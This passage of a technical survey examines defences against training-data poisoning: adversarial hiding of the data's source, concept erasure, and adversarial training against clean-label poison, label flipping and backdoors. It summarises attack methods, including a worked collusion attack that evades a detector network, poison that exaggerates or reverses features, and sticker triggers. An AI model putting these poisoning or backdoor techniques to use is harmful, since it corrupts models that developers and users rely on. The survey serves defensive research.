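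Hayes and Ohrimenko conclude that the classifier learns only trends that all parties share and nothing from the contaminated records. The theorem supports a weaker conclusion, because it applies only when a party's identity determines Z. Z then has the same value for all of that party's records, as it does when Z is whether the party is malicious. But a malicious bank may falsify only some of its records, and only some of its applicants have the targeted attribute. The bank's identity doesn't determine whether a given record is falsified or whether the applicant has that attribute, so the theorem doesn't rule out outputs that depend on either.

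### A false link that the second network cannot detect

The following example, which is this reference's own analysis and not a published result, shows that the gap matters. Ten parties each hold 2,000 records, 200 of which have an attribute a. In honest data, the label L appears on 25 per cent of records with a and 25 per cent of records without it. Seven of the parties collude by giving the label L to all their records with a and removing it from enough other records to keep their overall share of L at 25 per cent.

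| | Each honest party | Each colluding party | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records with a | 200 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Records with a and label L | 50 | 200 | 1,550 |
| Records without a | 1,800 | 1,800 | 18,000 |
| Records without a but with label L | 450 | 300 | 3,450 |
| All records with label L | 500 | 500 | 5,000 |

In the pool, 77.5 per cent of records with attribute a now have the label L, compared with about 19 per cent of the others. If no other attribute is related to the label, the model that fits the pool best gives L these same probabilities, and so assigns L to everyone with a. A model trained on clean data would assign L to none of them, so contamination accuracy rises from 0 to 100 per cent.

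The second network, g, cannot tell the parties apart from these outputs, because each of the ten has 200 records with the high output and 1,800 with the low one. Since the model's outputs are independent of the party and no other model fits the pooled labels better, this model solves the min-max problem exactly. The theorem holds, because the outputs do not reveal whether a record came from a malicious party, but the false link remains. A larger c would not help, because g can already only guess.

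The colluders can get past g without keeping the share of L at 25 per cent, although keeping it there would help them pass a simple check on the labels. The scores that g receives depend only on a record's attributes, and the colluders have changed only labels. If the parties' attributes follow the same distribution, changing labels alone cannot help g tell the parties apart, whatever f learns.

The attack that Hayes and Ohrimenko tested is easier to detect because it inserts the attribute. If one party in the example wrote a into 1,000 randomly chosen records, it would hold about 1,100 records with a, compared with 200 at each other party. If f's outputs revealed the attribute, g could give that party a probability of 38 per cent (1,100 out of 2,900), and f could avoid the penalty by not using the attribute. In the paper's test of collusion on News20, the inserted word is also more common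 in the attackers' data, appearing in 10 per cent of their postings and 5 per cent of the other parties'.

The defence may still make the attack harder. An attacker who cannot insert the attribute has to work with the records that already have it. A single party that relabelled all its own such records as L would raise L's share of the pool's records with attribute a from 25 to only 32.5 per cent, too little to change the model's answer. Four parties would have to collude to push the share above half. An attacker using a word that no honest party uses would have to insert it.

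The second network could detect the relabelling if it compared only records with the same label. Louppe and colleagues also describe this form of training, which requires the outputs to be independent of the unwanted variable within each label. In the example, 40 per cent of a colluder's records with label L have the attribute, compared with 10 per cent of an honest party's, so the network could tell the two apart as long as f used the attribute. However, this training would also penalise f for using an attribute whose link to the label really does differ between honest parties.

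A NeurIPS reviewer asked how attackers might adapt if they knew about the defence. Hayes and Ohrimenko cited the guarantees of the min-max game in reply. The reviewer noted that convergence depended in practice on the choice of c, but the relabelling attack would succeed even with perfect convergence. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the defence or a test of an adaptive attack against it.

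Hiding an attribute can fail even when the second network is trained to guess the attribute itself instead of who supplied the data. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, describe a classifier that predicts people's profession and should ignore their gender. It combines a profession feature and a gender feature into a single number. Two combinations predict the profession perfectly and leave the second network only 50 per cent accurate at guessing gender, but only one of them ignores gender. Training selects the other if it separates the professions by a wider margin.

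Kumar and colleagues' proof assumes simple linear layers and a loss that rewards wide margins, so they also ran experiments without these assumptions. They compared the classifier's accuracy with that of a classifier that does not use the attribute, on records that break the usual correlation between the attribute and the label. One task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the classifier was supposed to ignore words such as "never" and "nobody". Adversarial training reduced its reliance on these words but did not come close to removing it. On two sets of tweets, adversarial training did not significantly reduce the classifier's reliance on the author's gender or race. In another test, they started with a classifier that did not use the attribute, and adversarial training made it start using the attribute.

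### The cost when parties really differ

Some parties have different data for honest reasons. Suppose one bank should refuse 20 per cent of its applicants and another 60 per cent. A model whose outputs are independent of the bank has to refuse the same share at both. Whatever that share is, the error rates at the two banks add up to at least 40 percentage points.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a general limit of this kind. In domain adaptation, a developer has labelled data from one source and wants the model to work on unlabelled data from another. Many methods train a second network to guess the source from the model's internal features, and train the model to make it fail. If A and B are the two sources, Y is the label and R is the features, the error rates satisfy

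$$\varepsilon_A+\varepsilon_B\;\ge\;\tfrac12\big(d(Y_A,Y_B)-d(R_A,R_B)\big)^2$$

whenever the labels differ at least as much as the features do. The distance d, called the Jensen–Shannon distance, is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. For the two banks, the labels are about 0.35 apart. If the features are identical, the formula guarantees a combined error of only about 6 percentage points, far below the 40 that follows from counting refusals. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always the tightest possible.

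They also show that hiding the source can do harm even when the labels are equally common in both sources. In their example, inputs from the first source lie between −1 and 0, and those above −½ have label 1. Inputs from the second lie between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ have label 1. Giving label 1 to anything between −½ and 1½, and label 0 to the rest, classifies every input correctly. Suppose the model adds 1 to every input from the first source and subtracts 1 from every input from the second. Both sources then fill the range from 0 to 1, and no network can tell them apart. But 0.7 should have label 1 if it came from the first source and label 0 if it came from the second. Every other shifted number also has opposite labels in the two sources, so any classifier that uses these numbers gets each one wrong for exactly one source.

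This mistake is less likely in Hayes and Ohrimenko's setting, because the server has labels from every party and the mistake would raise f's loss. In domain adaptation, the training loss does not reveal the error. When Zhao and colleagues trained networks to transfer between three collections of digit images, accuracy on the new collection rose for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the training data kept improving. They attribute the decline to differences in how often each digit occurred.

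Given these results, the loss of 0.6 percentage points in the test by occupation seems surprisingly small, since people in different occupations have very different levels of education. This may be partly because the defence had not made the outputs independent of the party. A new network could still identify the party 19.3 per cent of the time, well above chance. A larger c might have hidden the party better but reduced accuracy more.

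Louppe and colleagues expected such conflicts. When the unwanted variable affects where the correct boundary between the labels lies, no classifier can be both as accurate as possible and independent of that variable, and the weight sets the compromise. Giving up accuracy can be worthwhile. In one of their physics tests, a weight of 10 made the classifier less accurate but also less sensitive to pile-up, the debris of other simultaneous collisions. This strengthened the statistical signal overall.

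Later work on concept erasure, the removal of an attribute from a model's internal features, deals with the same trade-off. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives mathematical limits on how much useful information can remain once the attribute is completely gone. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found a trade-off on every dataset it tested. When it removed gender from short biographies, stronger erasure beyond a certain point hid gender only slightly better and made the features much less useful.

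### Information that survives the training

During training, g may fail to identify the party even though the outputs still contain information about it. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, demonstrated this problem with tweets. Their classifier predicted either the sentiment of a tweet or whether it mentioned another user. They trained a second network to guess the author's race, gender or age from the classifier's internal features, and its accuracy soon fell to about 50 per cent, or chance. They then stopped training the classifier and trained a new network of the same design to guess the attribute from the same features.

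| Classifier's task | Hidden attribute | New network's accuracy, ordinary training | New network's accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention of a user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention of a user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention of a user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed some of the information, but much less than the second network's failure suggested. This may be partly because the second network had to learn from features that kept changing, while the new one trained on a fixed set. Using larger second networks, heavier weights or several second networks at once helped in some cases, but never removed the information completely. With five second networks, the new network's accuracy on race in the sentiment task fell only from 56.0 to 54.8 per cent.

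*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up study that Elazar co-wrote, questioned part of this evidence. It took the networks that guessed gender and age and tested them on text from other samples. Their accuracy was mostly close to 50 per cent, even for classifiers trained without an adversary. The networks had apparently learned coincidences in one collection of tweets. Barrett and colleagues stress that their result shows only that the earlier test could not settle whether adversarial training works for gender and age. They did not repeat the tests on race, for which Elazar and Goldberg had already used 166,000 tweets that played no part in the adversarial training. In that test, the new network was right 59.7 per cent of the time.

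Hayes and Ohrimenko's second network receives only f's final scores, which can hold less hidden information than a long list of internal features. They also trained a new network to check the result, as Elazar and Goldberg recommend, but they ran this check only on the training records.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports that existing erasure methods fail against networks that can use nonlinear patterns. Its own method held up against such networks on several datasets and language models.

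### Hiding which hospital a patient came from

The defence was also meant to protect privacy. Suppose several hospitals train a model together, and someone who has a patient's record wants to find out which hospital supplied it. Knowing the hospital can reveal more, such as roughly where the patient lives. Hayes and Ohrimenko call protection against this attack "party-level membership privacy". Later research calls the attack "source inference" or "source-level membership inference". *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) distinguishes it from the more familiar attack that finds out whether a record was in the training data at all.

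For privacy, the theorem needs no assumption about contaminated data. If the outputs are independent of the party, nobody can identify the party from the outputs alone. The fall from 64.2 to 19.3 per cent in the test by occupation is therefore direct evidence of better, though not complete, privacy. Barrett and colleagues' objection matters less here, because a pattern that exists only in the training records is enough to expose the people in them. The guarantee does not cover what the record itself reveals, such as a postcode that may identify the hospital.

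In federated learning, the server receives a separate update from each member, so hiding who supplied the data in the model's outputs is not enough. *Protection against Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (Athanasiou, Jung and Palamidessi, 2024) proposes that a trusted intermediary encode and mix the updates before the server receives them. In preliminary experiments, this made source inference much less accurate without making the joint model worse. The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) still lists source inference among the threats to federated learning.

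### Unstable training and later uses

The guarantees also depend on training reaching a solution. Louppe and colleagues assume that g becomes as good as possible after each change to f, and that f changes in small enough steps. They had no proof that the actual procedure converges, in which g gets only a limited number of updates each time. Hayes and Ohrimenko likewise warn that training may never find the best classifier, even if one exists.

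In Elazar and Goldberg's experiments on the sentiment task, the classifier never did better than chance when the second network had a weight of 5. With five second networks, it learned nothing for the first five passes through the data, and with ten it could not learn the task at all. A defender who raises c to hide the party more thoroughly could run into the same problem.

*Stabilizing Adversarial Nets With Prediction Methods* (2017) proposes a partial remedy. Before updating one network, the program predicts the other network's next state and uses that in place of its current state. In one test, a classifier was trained to tell odd digits from even ones while ignoring visual noise, which was more common on the odd digits. With a popular optimiser at its default settings, prediction stabilised training that was otherwise unstable. It made hardly any difference when training took smaller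 steps.

Researchers have since used similar methods mainly to help parties with different data train together. In *FedAL* (2023), a network on the server guesses which party's model produced an output, and the parties train their models to make it fail, which brings the models' predictions closer together. *FedCiR* (2023) trains the parties' models to extract features that do not depend on the party. Both aim to handle honest differences between the parties, not poisoning.

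A developer who does not know who supplied each image cannot use any of these methods, but can still train the model on altered versions of the images, which requires only the images and their labels.

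## Training on worst-case input changes when training inputs have been subtly altered

Tao and colleagues showed that adversarial training on perturbed inputs, which Mądry and colleagues developed against evasion, can also protect a model whose training images have been altered. In the attacks they study, the attacker uses clean-label poison, slightly changing many or all of the training images to reduce the model's overall accuracy.

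Such an attacker may be a rival or a company protecting its own data. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) give the example of a social media company that alters users' photographs before publishing them, so that anyone who scrapes them cannot train a useful model.

### Why training near an altered image covers the original

Let 𝒟 be the distribution of the original examples and 𝒟̂ the distribution after the attacker has moved each input by at most ε. The ordinary risk is a model's average loss on unchanged inputs. The adversarial risk is its average loss when each input undergoes the worst change of at most ε. Tao and colleagues prove that for any model f,

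$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(f(x),y)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{(x',y)\sim\widehat{\mathcal{D}}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(f(x'+\delta),\,y)\Big]$$

The left side is the ordinary risk on the original data, which the developer cares about but cannot measure. The right side is the adversarial risk on the altered data, which the developer tries to minimise through adversarial training.

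If the attacker changed an image by at most ε, the original lies within ε of the altered version. Suppose ε is 8 and the attacker raised a pixel from 100 to 106. The defender then considers every value from 98 to 114, which includes the original 100. The worst loss within ε of the altered image is therefore at least the loss on the original, and averaging over all images proves the theorem.

The proof holds for any model and any choice of alterations, as long as the labels stay the same, the defender's budget is at least as large as the attacker's, and both measure changes in the same way. Tao and colleagues also assume that the defender treats the examples as random draws from a distribution. If the order of the examples matters, an attacker might exploit it. In practice, the defender has a limited number of examples and only approximates the worst change to each, so a low training loss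 does not strictly guarantee a low ordinary risk.

### An example with one strong clue and 10,000 weak ones

Tao and colleagues use a simple model to explain what the attacker exploits. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. An input has one strong feature, which follows a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation σ, and d weak features, each with mean ηy and the same standard deviation. With σ = 1, η = 0.01 and d = 10,000, a single weak feature predicts the label correctly only 50.4 per cent of the time, but all 10,000 together carry as much information as the strong one.

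A linear classifier gives the strong feature a weight of 1 and each weak feature a weight v, adds everything up and predicts the sign of the total. Its accuracy on clean data is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+d\,\eta\,v}{\sigma\sqrt{1+d\,v^2}}\right)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+100v}{\sqrt{1+10{,}000\,v^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Ordinary training on clean data gives v = 0.01, so the fraction is 2/√2 and accuracy is 92.1 per cent.

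Suppose the attacker can move each feature by 0.02, a fiftieth of its standard deviation. If the attacker reverses the weak features, their mean becomes −0.01 times the label. Ordinary training then gives v = −0.01, the fraction is 0, and accuracy on clean data falls to 50 per cent, the same as guessing. If the attacker instead exaggerates the weak features, making their mean 0.03 times the label, the model relies on them too much and its accuracy is 89.7 per cent. With 40,000 weak features, reversing them would reduce accuracy to 9 per cent.

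Adversarial training with a budget of 0.02 has different effects under the two attacks. When the weak features are reversed, the worst-case change can make them count against the correct label whether the model gives them a positive or a negative weight, so the best weight is v = 0. The model then uses only the strong feature and is right 84.1 per cent of the time. When the weak features are exaggerated, the worst-case change reduces their mean from 0.03 to 0.01, its original value. The model learns almost the same weights as on clean data, and its accuracy returns to about 92.1 per cent.

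### Results on images

Tao and colleagues then tested the defence on CIFAR-10. They altered every training image, changing no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and adversarially trained a ResNet-18 with the same limit on input changes. The table shows accuracy on clean test images.

| Alteration | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62% | 85.18% |
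| Each image changed to resemble another class | 15.70% | 84.18% |
| Each image changed to be easier to recognise | 61.35% | 86.74% |
| One pattern per class, resembling another class | 9.40% | 86.37% |
| One pattern per class, making it easier to recognise | 13.58% | 83.18% |
| One random pattern per class | 10.12% | 84.57% |
| Changes designed by a second network | 15.76% | 82.84% |

The random patterns took about six seconds to make, while the second network needed five days. Every altered picture still showed its subject, but the classifier trained on random patterns seemed to rely only on the patterns. Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped against most of the attacks, so searching for the worst change seems to matter. Each figure comes from a single training run.

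In this experiment, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean data by 9.4 percentage points. Fowl and colleagues point to a much larger loss on ImageNet, where it reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.13 to 47.91 per cent with no poisoned data. A developer would need good reason to expect an attack before accepting such a loss.

The defender may not need the full budget that the theorem requires. In another test, Tao and colleagues limited the total size of each alteration instead of the change to each pixel. The attacker's budget was 0.5, but the defender did best with about 0.4 against patterns designed with a classifier, 0.25 against changes made image by image and 0.1 against random patterns. In these tests, a smaller budget could still remove the false clue and did less harm to the useful ones.

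The kind of input change used in adversarial training matters as well as its size. Tao and colleagues used pictures with a handwritten 0 above a car or a 1 above a truck, with the digit as the false clue. Ordinarily trained models relied only on the digits, so random digits reduced their accuracy to about 49 per cent. Adversarial training that allowed moderate changes to every pixel hardly improved that accuracy. When the defender allowed any change to the digit and none to the photograph, accuracy with random digits rose to between 88.6 and 91.2 per cent. However, that defender knew where the false clue was, and a developer facing a real attack may not.

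### Teaching the model another class's features

Fowl and colleagues made a stronger poison with a method common in evasion attacks. They trained a classifier on clean images, then used projected gradient descent to alter each image until the classifier misclassified it. They put the altered images in the training set with their original labels.

For example, they would change a picture of a dog so that the first classifier identified it as a cat, but leave the label "dog". The new model learned to associate cat features with the label "dog", so it classified real cats as dogs. It confused the same classes that the poison had paired, which supports this explanation. When they gave the altered images the labels that the first classifier assigned them, accuracy rose from 6.25 to 75.69 per cent. A real developer could not relabel the images this way without the attacker's classifier or enough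 clean data to train a similar one.

On CIFAR-10, altering every training image reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.56 per cent to between 6 and 7 per cent, below the 10 per cent expected from guessing. On ImageNet, the version of the attack that paired classes reduced accuracy from 66.56 to 1.45 per cent. Fowl and colleagues tried seven defences on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training restored accuracy to 83.01 per cent. The next best defence, a form of differentially private training, reached 24.61 per cent.

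These results support Tao and colleagues' theorem in tests with a much more damaging poison than random patterns. But the poison came from an ordinary classifier, which relies on fragile clues that adversarial training largely stops a model from using. Later attackers used adversarially trained models to find clues that a model would still learn under this defence.

### When the upper bound is too loose

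A theorem that limits a model's error is useful only if the limit is low. In the example with 10,000 weak features, a model that uses only the strong feature has an error rate of 15.9 per cent, and with a budget of 0.02 its bound is 16.4 per cent. With a budget of 1, the defender would also have to consider changes that cancel the strong feature. No linear classifier could then get its worst-case error below 50 per cent, and one that always gave the same answer would do as well as any other. The theorem would still be true, but adversarial training would no longer lead to an accurate model.

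*Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) describes developers in a similar position, facing an attacker who may change each pixel's value by up to 32, four times the usual limit. Even with this larger limit, poison made with an ordinary classifier had almost no effect on adversarial training. Poison made with an adversarially trained classifier worked better, provided that the attacker made all images of a class resemble the same other class. It worked best when the attacker kept retraining that classifier on the latest version of the poison.

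They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several budgets and measured its accuracy on clean test images.

| Defender's budget | Clean training data | Altered training data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.62% | 18.05% |
| 4 | 90.17% | 22.16% |
| 8 | 85.14% | 56.52% |
| 16 | 67.94% | 67.36% |
| 32 | 34.50% | 32.53% |

The theorem applies only when the defender's budget is 32. At that budget, poisoning lowers accuracy by only two percentage points, but the model is wrong about two thirds of the time even when trained on clean data. Training on altered data gives the highest accuracy with a budget of 16, which is too small for the theorem to apply. That accuracy is still 27 points below the 94.60 per cent that ordinary training achieves on clean data. A developer also would not know which budget the attacker had used.

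This attack might also go unnoticed during training. With a budget of 8, the model correctly classified more than 95 per cent of the training images even after worst-case changes, compared with about 70 per cent on clean data. Its poor performance would be obvious only on clean test images.

### Equal budgets and entangled features

These results did not settle whether an attacker needs a larger budget than the defender. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) challenged the common view that it does in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* Their attack alters images so that the features of different classes overlap, which they call "entangled features". This makes the data less useful for training, with or without adversarial training, as they showed on CIFAR-10 with equal budgets for attacker and defender.

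This is compatible with the theorem, as a simple example shows. Suppose a picture of a cat and one of a dog differ by 20 in each pixel. A defender with a budget of 8 wants a model to label correctly every input within 8 per pixel of each picture. These two regions do not touch, because 8 + 8 is less than 20, so a model can label both correctly throughout. An attacker with the same budget moves each picture by 8 towards the other, leaving a gap of 4. The regions around the altered pictures overlap, so no model can label both correctly throughout. Each original picture is still within the region around its altered version, so the theorem holds, but the adversarial risk on the altered pictures can no longer be low.

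Wen and colleagues also found that ordinary models are vulnerable to poison in fragile features, which small changes can reverse, while adversarially trained models are vulnerable to poison in robust features. A hybrid attack can use both, so the attacker doesn't need to know which kind of training the developer will choose.

In *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023) use a more visible poison, putting a tiny sticker on each training image to reduce the accuracy of an adversarially trained model. A sticker can change a few pixels by a large amount, so training against small changes to every pixel does not necessarily protect against it. They suggest that the sticker could also warn data collectors not to use the image.

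Zhang and colleagues' other attack causes an error on one chosen image, which a limit on the average loss cannot rule out. It adapts Geiping and colleagues' gradient matching. The usual version fails because adversarial training alters the poisoned images again before the model learns from them. The attacker therefore prepares the poison on an adversarially trained model and allows for those further changes. Zhang and colleagues argue that the attacker must be able to make larger changes than the developer does in training to change the model's answer on the unaltered target, but that smaller changes may be enough for slightly altered versions of it. They also acknowledge that the developer could adapt to the attack.

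### Accurate on clean images but easier to fool

A developer may also use adversarial training to resist evasion, but Tao and colleagues' theorem limits errors only on unaltered inputs. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) showed in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* that an attacker can weaken a model's resistance to evasion while making it more accurate on unaltered images.

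The poison exaggerates the features that already point to the correct label. In the example with 10,000 weak features, the attacker moves every feature by 0.02 towards the correct label, and the defender's worst-case changes of 0.02 move it back. Training therefore produces the same classifier as ordinary training on clean data, with 92.1 per cent accuracy. If a user of the finished model can also change each feature by 0.02, accuracy falls to about 49 per cent. Adversarial training on clean data would have produced a model that uses only the strong feature, with 83.6 per cent accuracy under the same changes.

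On CIFAR-10, the poison raised an adversarially trained model's accuracy on clean images from 82.17 to 88.07 per cent. Its robust accuracy, the share of test images it labels correctly after an attacker has altered them, fell from 50.63 to 37.61 per cent. The poisoning and the adversarial training both used a perturbation budget of 8. A developer who tested only on clean images would see an improvement and miss the loss of robustness.

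The developer can restore robustness by doubling the budget. A user can move a clean image by ε and the poisoner has already moved it by ε, so their versions differ by at most 2ε. Training with a budget of 2ε covers every change the user can make. In practice, a budget of 14 was enough to raise robust accuracy to 52.92 per cent, with 80.00 per cent accuracy on clean images. The larger budget risks the loose bound that Wang and colleagues exploited, though the loss of accuracy here was small.

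### What happens when part of the data is clean

Most of these experiments altered every training image, which is realistic if a company poisons its own dataset before releasing it. But an outsider who contributes to a large collection usually controls only part of it. The table shows the results of three of the attacks on CIFAR-10 when some training images stay clean. The first two rows give accuracy on clean images, and the last gives robust accuracy.

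| Poison and training method | All clean | 20% altered | 80% altered | Clean 20% alone | All altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fowl and colleagues, ordinary training | 94.56% | 93.65% | 88.23% | 87.90% | 6.25% |
| Wang and colleagues, adversarial training | 85.14% | 84.69% | 80.57% | 73.98% | 56.52% |
| Tao and colleagues (2022), adversarial training | 50.63% | 50.56% | 43.66% | 37.99% | 37.61% |

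Altering a fifth of the images reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in the first two tests and hardly affected robustness in the third. Even when four fifths were altered, the model learned most of what it needed from the clean images. The "clean 20% alone" column shows the results if the developer found and removed all the altered images. They are no better than the results with the altered images included, and are clearly worse for the two attacks on adversarial training. These attacks may therefore make the altered images less useful without otherwise doing much damage to the model.

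An attacker who alters only a small share of the training data can do more damage by altering every example of one class. In a face-recognition test, Fowl and colleagues altered only the pictures of the people they wanted to protect. The model's accuracy on those people fell from 86 to 8 per cent, because it had no clean pictures of them to learn from.

Developers can reduce the damage by adding clean data. When Tao and colleagues added clean images to a poisoned set of house-number images, accuracy improved with both ordinary and adversarial training. They recommend using extra clean data together with adversarial training.

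### Changed labels fall outside the theorem

The theorem assumes that each original example is near its altered version. If the attacker changes a label, no change to the input can restore the original example. Adversarial training then teaches the model to give the wrong label to the input and everything within ε of it.

If a share p of the labels is wrong, a weaker version of the bound still holds for error rates. The ordinary error rate is at most the adversarial error rate on the altered data plus p, since at worst every mislabelled example is an error. If p is 0.4, this adds 40 percentage points, which makes the bound nearly useless. If p is 0.005, it adds only half a point to the average, but those errors may all fall on one small group of inputs.

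In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) tested label flipping on network traffic from internet-connected devices, using five tree-based classifiers that update as new records arrive. For each batch, after any poisoning, their "adversarial training" creates another example with the same attack and trains on both. It does not look for the worst small change to an input. The table shows accuracy without and then with this procedure.

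| Classifier | No labels flipped | 40% flipped | All flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding Tree | 94.2% → 5.8% | 94.2% → 5.8% | 5.8% → 5.8% |
| Hoeffding Adaptive Tree | 94.2% → 94.2% | 94.2% → 5.8% | 5.8% → 70.3% |
| Leveraging Bagging | 89.8% → 42.9% | 19.1% → 29.6% | 5.8% → 54.3% |
| Streaming Random Patches | 93.6% → 11.2% | 28.6% → 15.3% | 5.5% → 90.6% |
| Adaptive Random Forest | 94.2% → 12.3% | 83.9% → 7.6% | 5.8% → 5.8% |

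The procedure made four of the five classifiers much worse when nobody had poisoned the data. It helped only one of them when 40 per cent of the labels were wrong. It helped three when all the labels were wrong, but few developers would face such an attack. Nwokoye and colleagues conclude that their findings support adversarial training, but the table better supports their other statement, that it did not consistently reduce the damage from label flipping.

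The procedure may explain this pattern. Flipping a correct label produces a wrong one, so the defence adds errors to clean data. With only two labels, flipping a wrong one corrects it, so the defence can also repair data in which every label is wrong. The repeated figures of 94.2 and 5.8 per cent suggest that some classifiers gave every record the same label, and the paper's precision figures fit this explanation. Nwokoye and colleagues have not yet repeated the runs or tested whether the differences could be due to chance.

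### Mislabelled malware that fools detectors

Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, show more clearly how much the labels matter. They used automated tools to alter malicious Windows programs until detectors classified them as harmless, then added some of these programs to the training data of a new detector. Adding such programs is a simple form of adversarial training if they are correctly labelled "malicious", but it poisons the training data if they are labelled "harmless".

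The wrong labels could arise even without an attacker inside the developer's company, because an altered program may also fool the detector that labels new training files. Košťál and Jureček simulated this by mislabelling anywhere from none to all of the added programs, which made up 0.1 to 20 per cent of the training data.

In one of their two datasets, the detector missed 26.1 per cent of altered malware before they added any of it to the training data. When they added altered programs amounting to 0.5 per cent of the training data, all labelled as harmless, it missed 92.8 per cent. Adding correctly labelled programs generally reduced the share it missed. If at least a fifth of the added programs had the wrong label, the detector did worse than before at every amount they tested.

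The poison hardly affected ordinary test results. The detector's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of malicious files it catches, was 0.996 both before and after the attack that raised the share of altered malware it missed to 92.8 per cent. The exact figures may not apply elsewhere, because this first dataset contained many similar files and the detector trained on it did badly on malware from the second dataset. The second dataset was more varied, and its detector already missed 72.9 per cent of altered malware. Training that detector on altered programs helped when few of them had wrong labels, but made it miss more malware when many did.

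The malware attack needs far less poisoned data than the attacks on general accuracy because it affects a small group of files about which the clean training data provides little information. Adversarial training reduces the average loss, which can be low even when the model has a high error rate on such a group or on inputs that contain a backdoor's trigger.

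## Training on worst-case input changes when the data hides a backdoor

Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training on perturbed inputs stops a backdoor. It made backdoors much more likely to work in one experiment and almost eliminated them in another. The difference depends mostly on whether the changes that the defender trains against can erase or imitate the trigger.

### More robust to evasion, more open to backdoors

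Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, trained pairs of networks on the same poisoned images, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. They put a small sticker in the bottom right corner of some images that already belonged to the attacker's target class, without changing the labels. The sticker was 3 by 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and 21 by 21 pixels on ImageNet. They poisoned 5 per cent of the training images, which on CIFAR-10 is half of the target class, because each class makes up a tenth of the data.

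The table shows how each measure changed when they replaced ordinary training with adversarial training.

| Dataset | Backdoor success | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17.2% → 67.2% | 0% → 93.4% | 99.1% → 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% → 99.9% | 0% → 48.9% | 90.0% → 79.3% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% → 65.4% | 0.1% → 18.4% | 72.4% → 55.5% |

The effect was even larger at a poisoning rate of 1 per cent on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training raised the backdoor's success rate from 15.2 to 88.9 per cent. At the 5 per cent rate, even a single-pixel sticker worked 69.8 per cent of the time after adversarial training, compared with 31.1 per cent after ordinary training. Weng and colleagues also tried a different kind of robust training, which comes with a proof that small input changes cannot alter some of the network's answers. On MNIST, it raised the backdoor's success rate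 from 36.3 to 92.4 per cent.

To find out why, they made saliency maps, which show the pixels that most affect a network's output. The adversarially trained network relied more on features that a person would notice. Adversarial training makes fragile features useless, so the network had to use more conspicuous ones, such as a sticker that always appears with the same label.

Adversarial training may also strengthen a clean-label backdoor. Turner and colleagues strengthened theirs by making each poisoned picture harder for a model to recognise. In every batch, a defender who trains on worst-case changes alters the poisoned pictures in much the same way.

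One of Weng and colleagues' results seems not to fit their explanation. They tried a trigger that removes the blue from a small region, which they regard as a faint feature that a robust network should ignore, but adversarial training raised its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 33.5 to 72.4 per cent. However, removing the blue can change a pixel's blue value by 100 or more, while the defender trained against changes of at most 8, so the trigger may be far too strong for those changes to hide even if it is hard for a person to see.

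The meta-reviewer for NeurIPS, where the paper appeared, thought the evidence supported a narrower claim, that robust networks rely on different features from ordinary ones and so learn triggers more readily when the trigger is consistent with the image's class. The stickers were all on correctly labelled images. Turner and colleagues found that an ordinary network often ignores the trigger in such images, so adversarial training could make the backdoor more effective. When the labels are wrong, an ordinary network usually learns the trigger anyway, so there is less room for adversarial training to make things worse.

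Weng and colleagues also tested how adversarial training affects other defences. Two of these look for poisoned images by their unusual activations inside a network. With adversarial training on CIFAR-10, they did no better than removing images from the attacker's class at random. About 50 per cent of the images they removed were poisoned when 5 per cent of the training data was poisoned, about 10 per cent when 1 per cent was, and about 5 per cent when 0.5 per cent was. Another defence, Neural Cleanse, reconstructs the trigger from the finished model and then trains the model to ignore it. It worked better on the adversarially trained network, where it cut the success rate of a complex trigger from 92.7 to 1.2 per cent, than on the ordinary network, where it cut the rate from 99.7 to 39.3 per cent. In all these comparisons, however, the ordinary network had learned from mislabelled poison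 and the adversarially trained one from correctly labelled poison, so the labels may account for some of the difference.

### When the trigger fits inside the budget

Manoj and Blum, who attribute backdoors to a model's spare capacity, take a much more favourable view of adversarial training. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a developer who uses it will either get a classifier that resists the backdoor or see a suspiciously high training loss.

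Suppose the attacker draws a faint X in the corner of a picture of a 3 and labels it 0. Adversarial training also tries every permitted change to clean pictures of a 3, including adding the faint X, and requires the answer 3 each time. A network that meets this requirement will almost certainly answer 3 for the poisoned picture too, which counts as an error because the label is 0. If the network resists the trigger, the poisoned examples therefore remain as errors in the training set, where the developer can see them.

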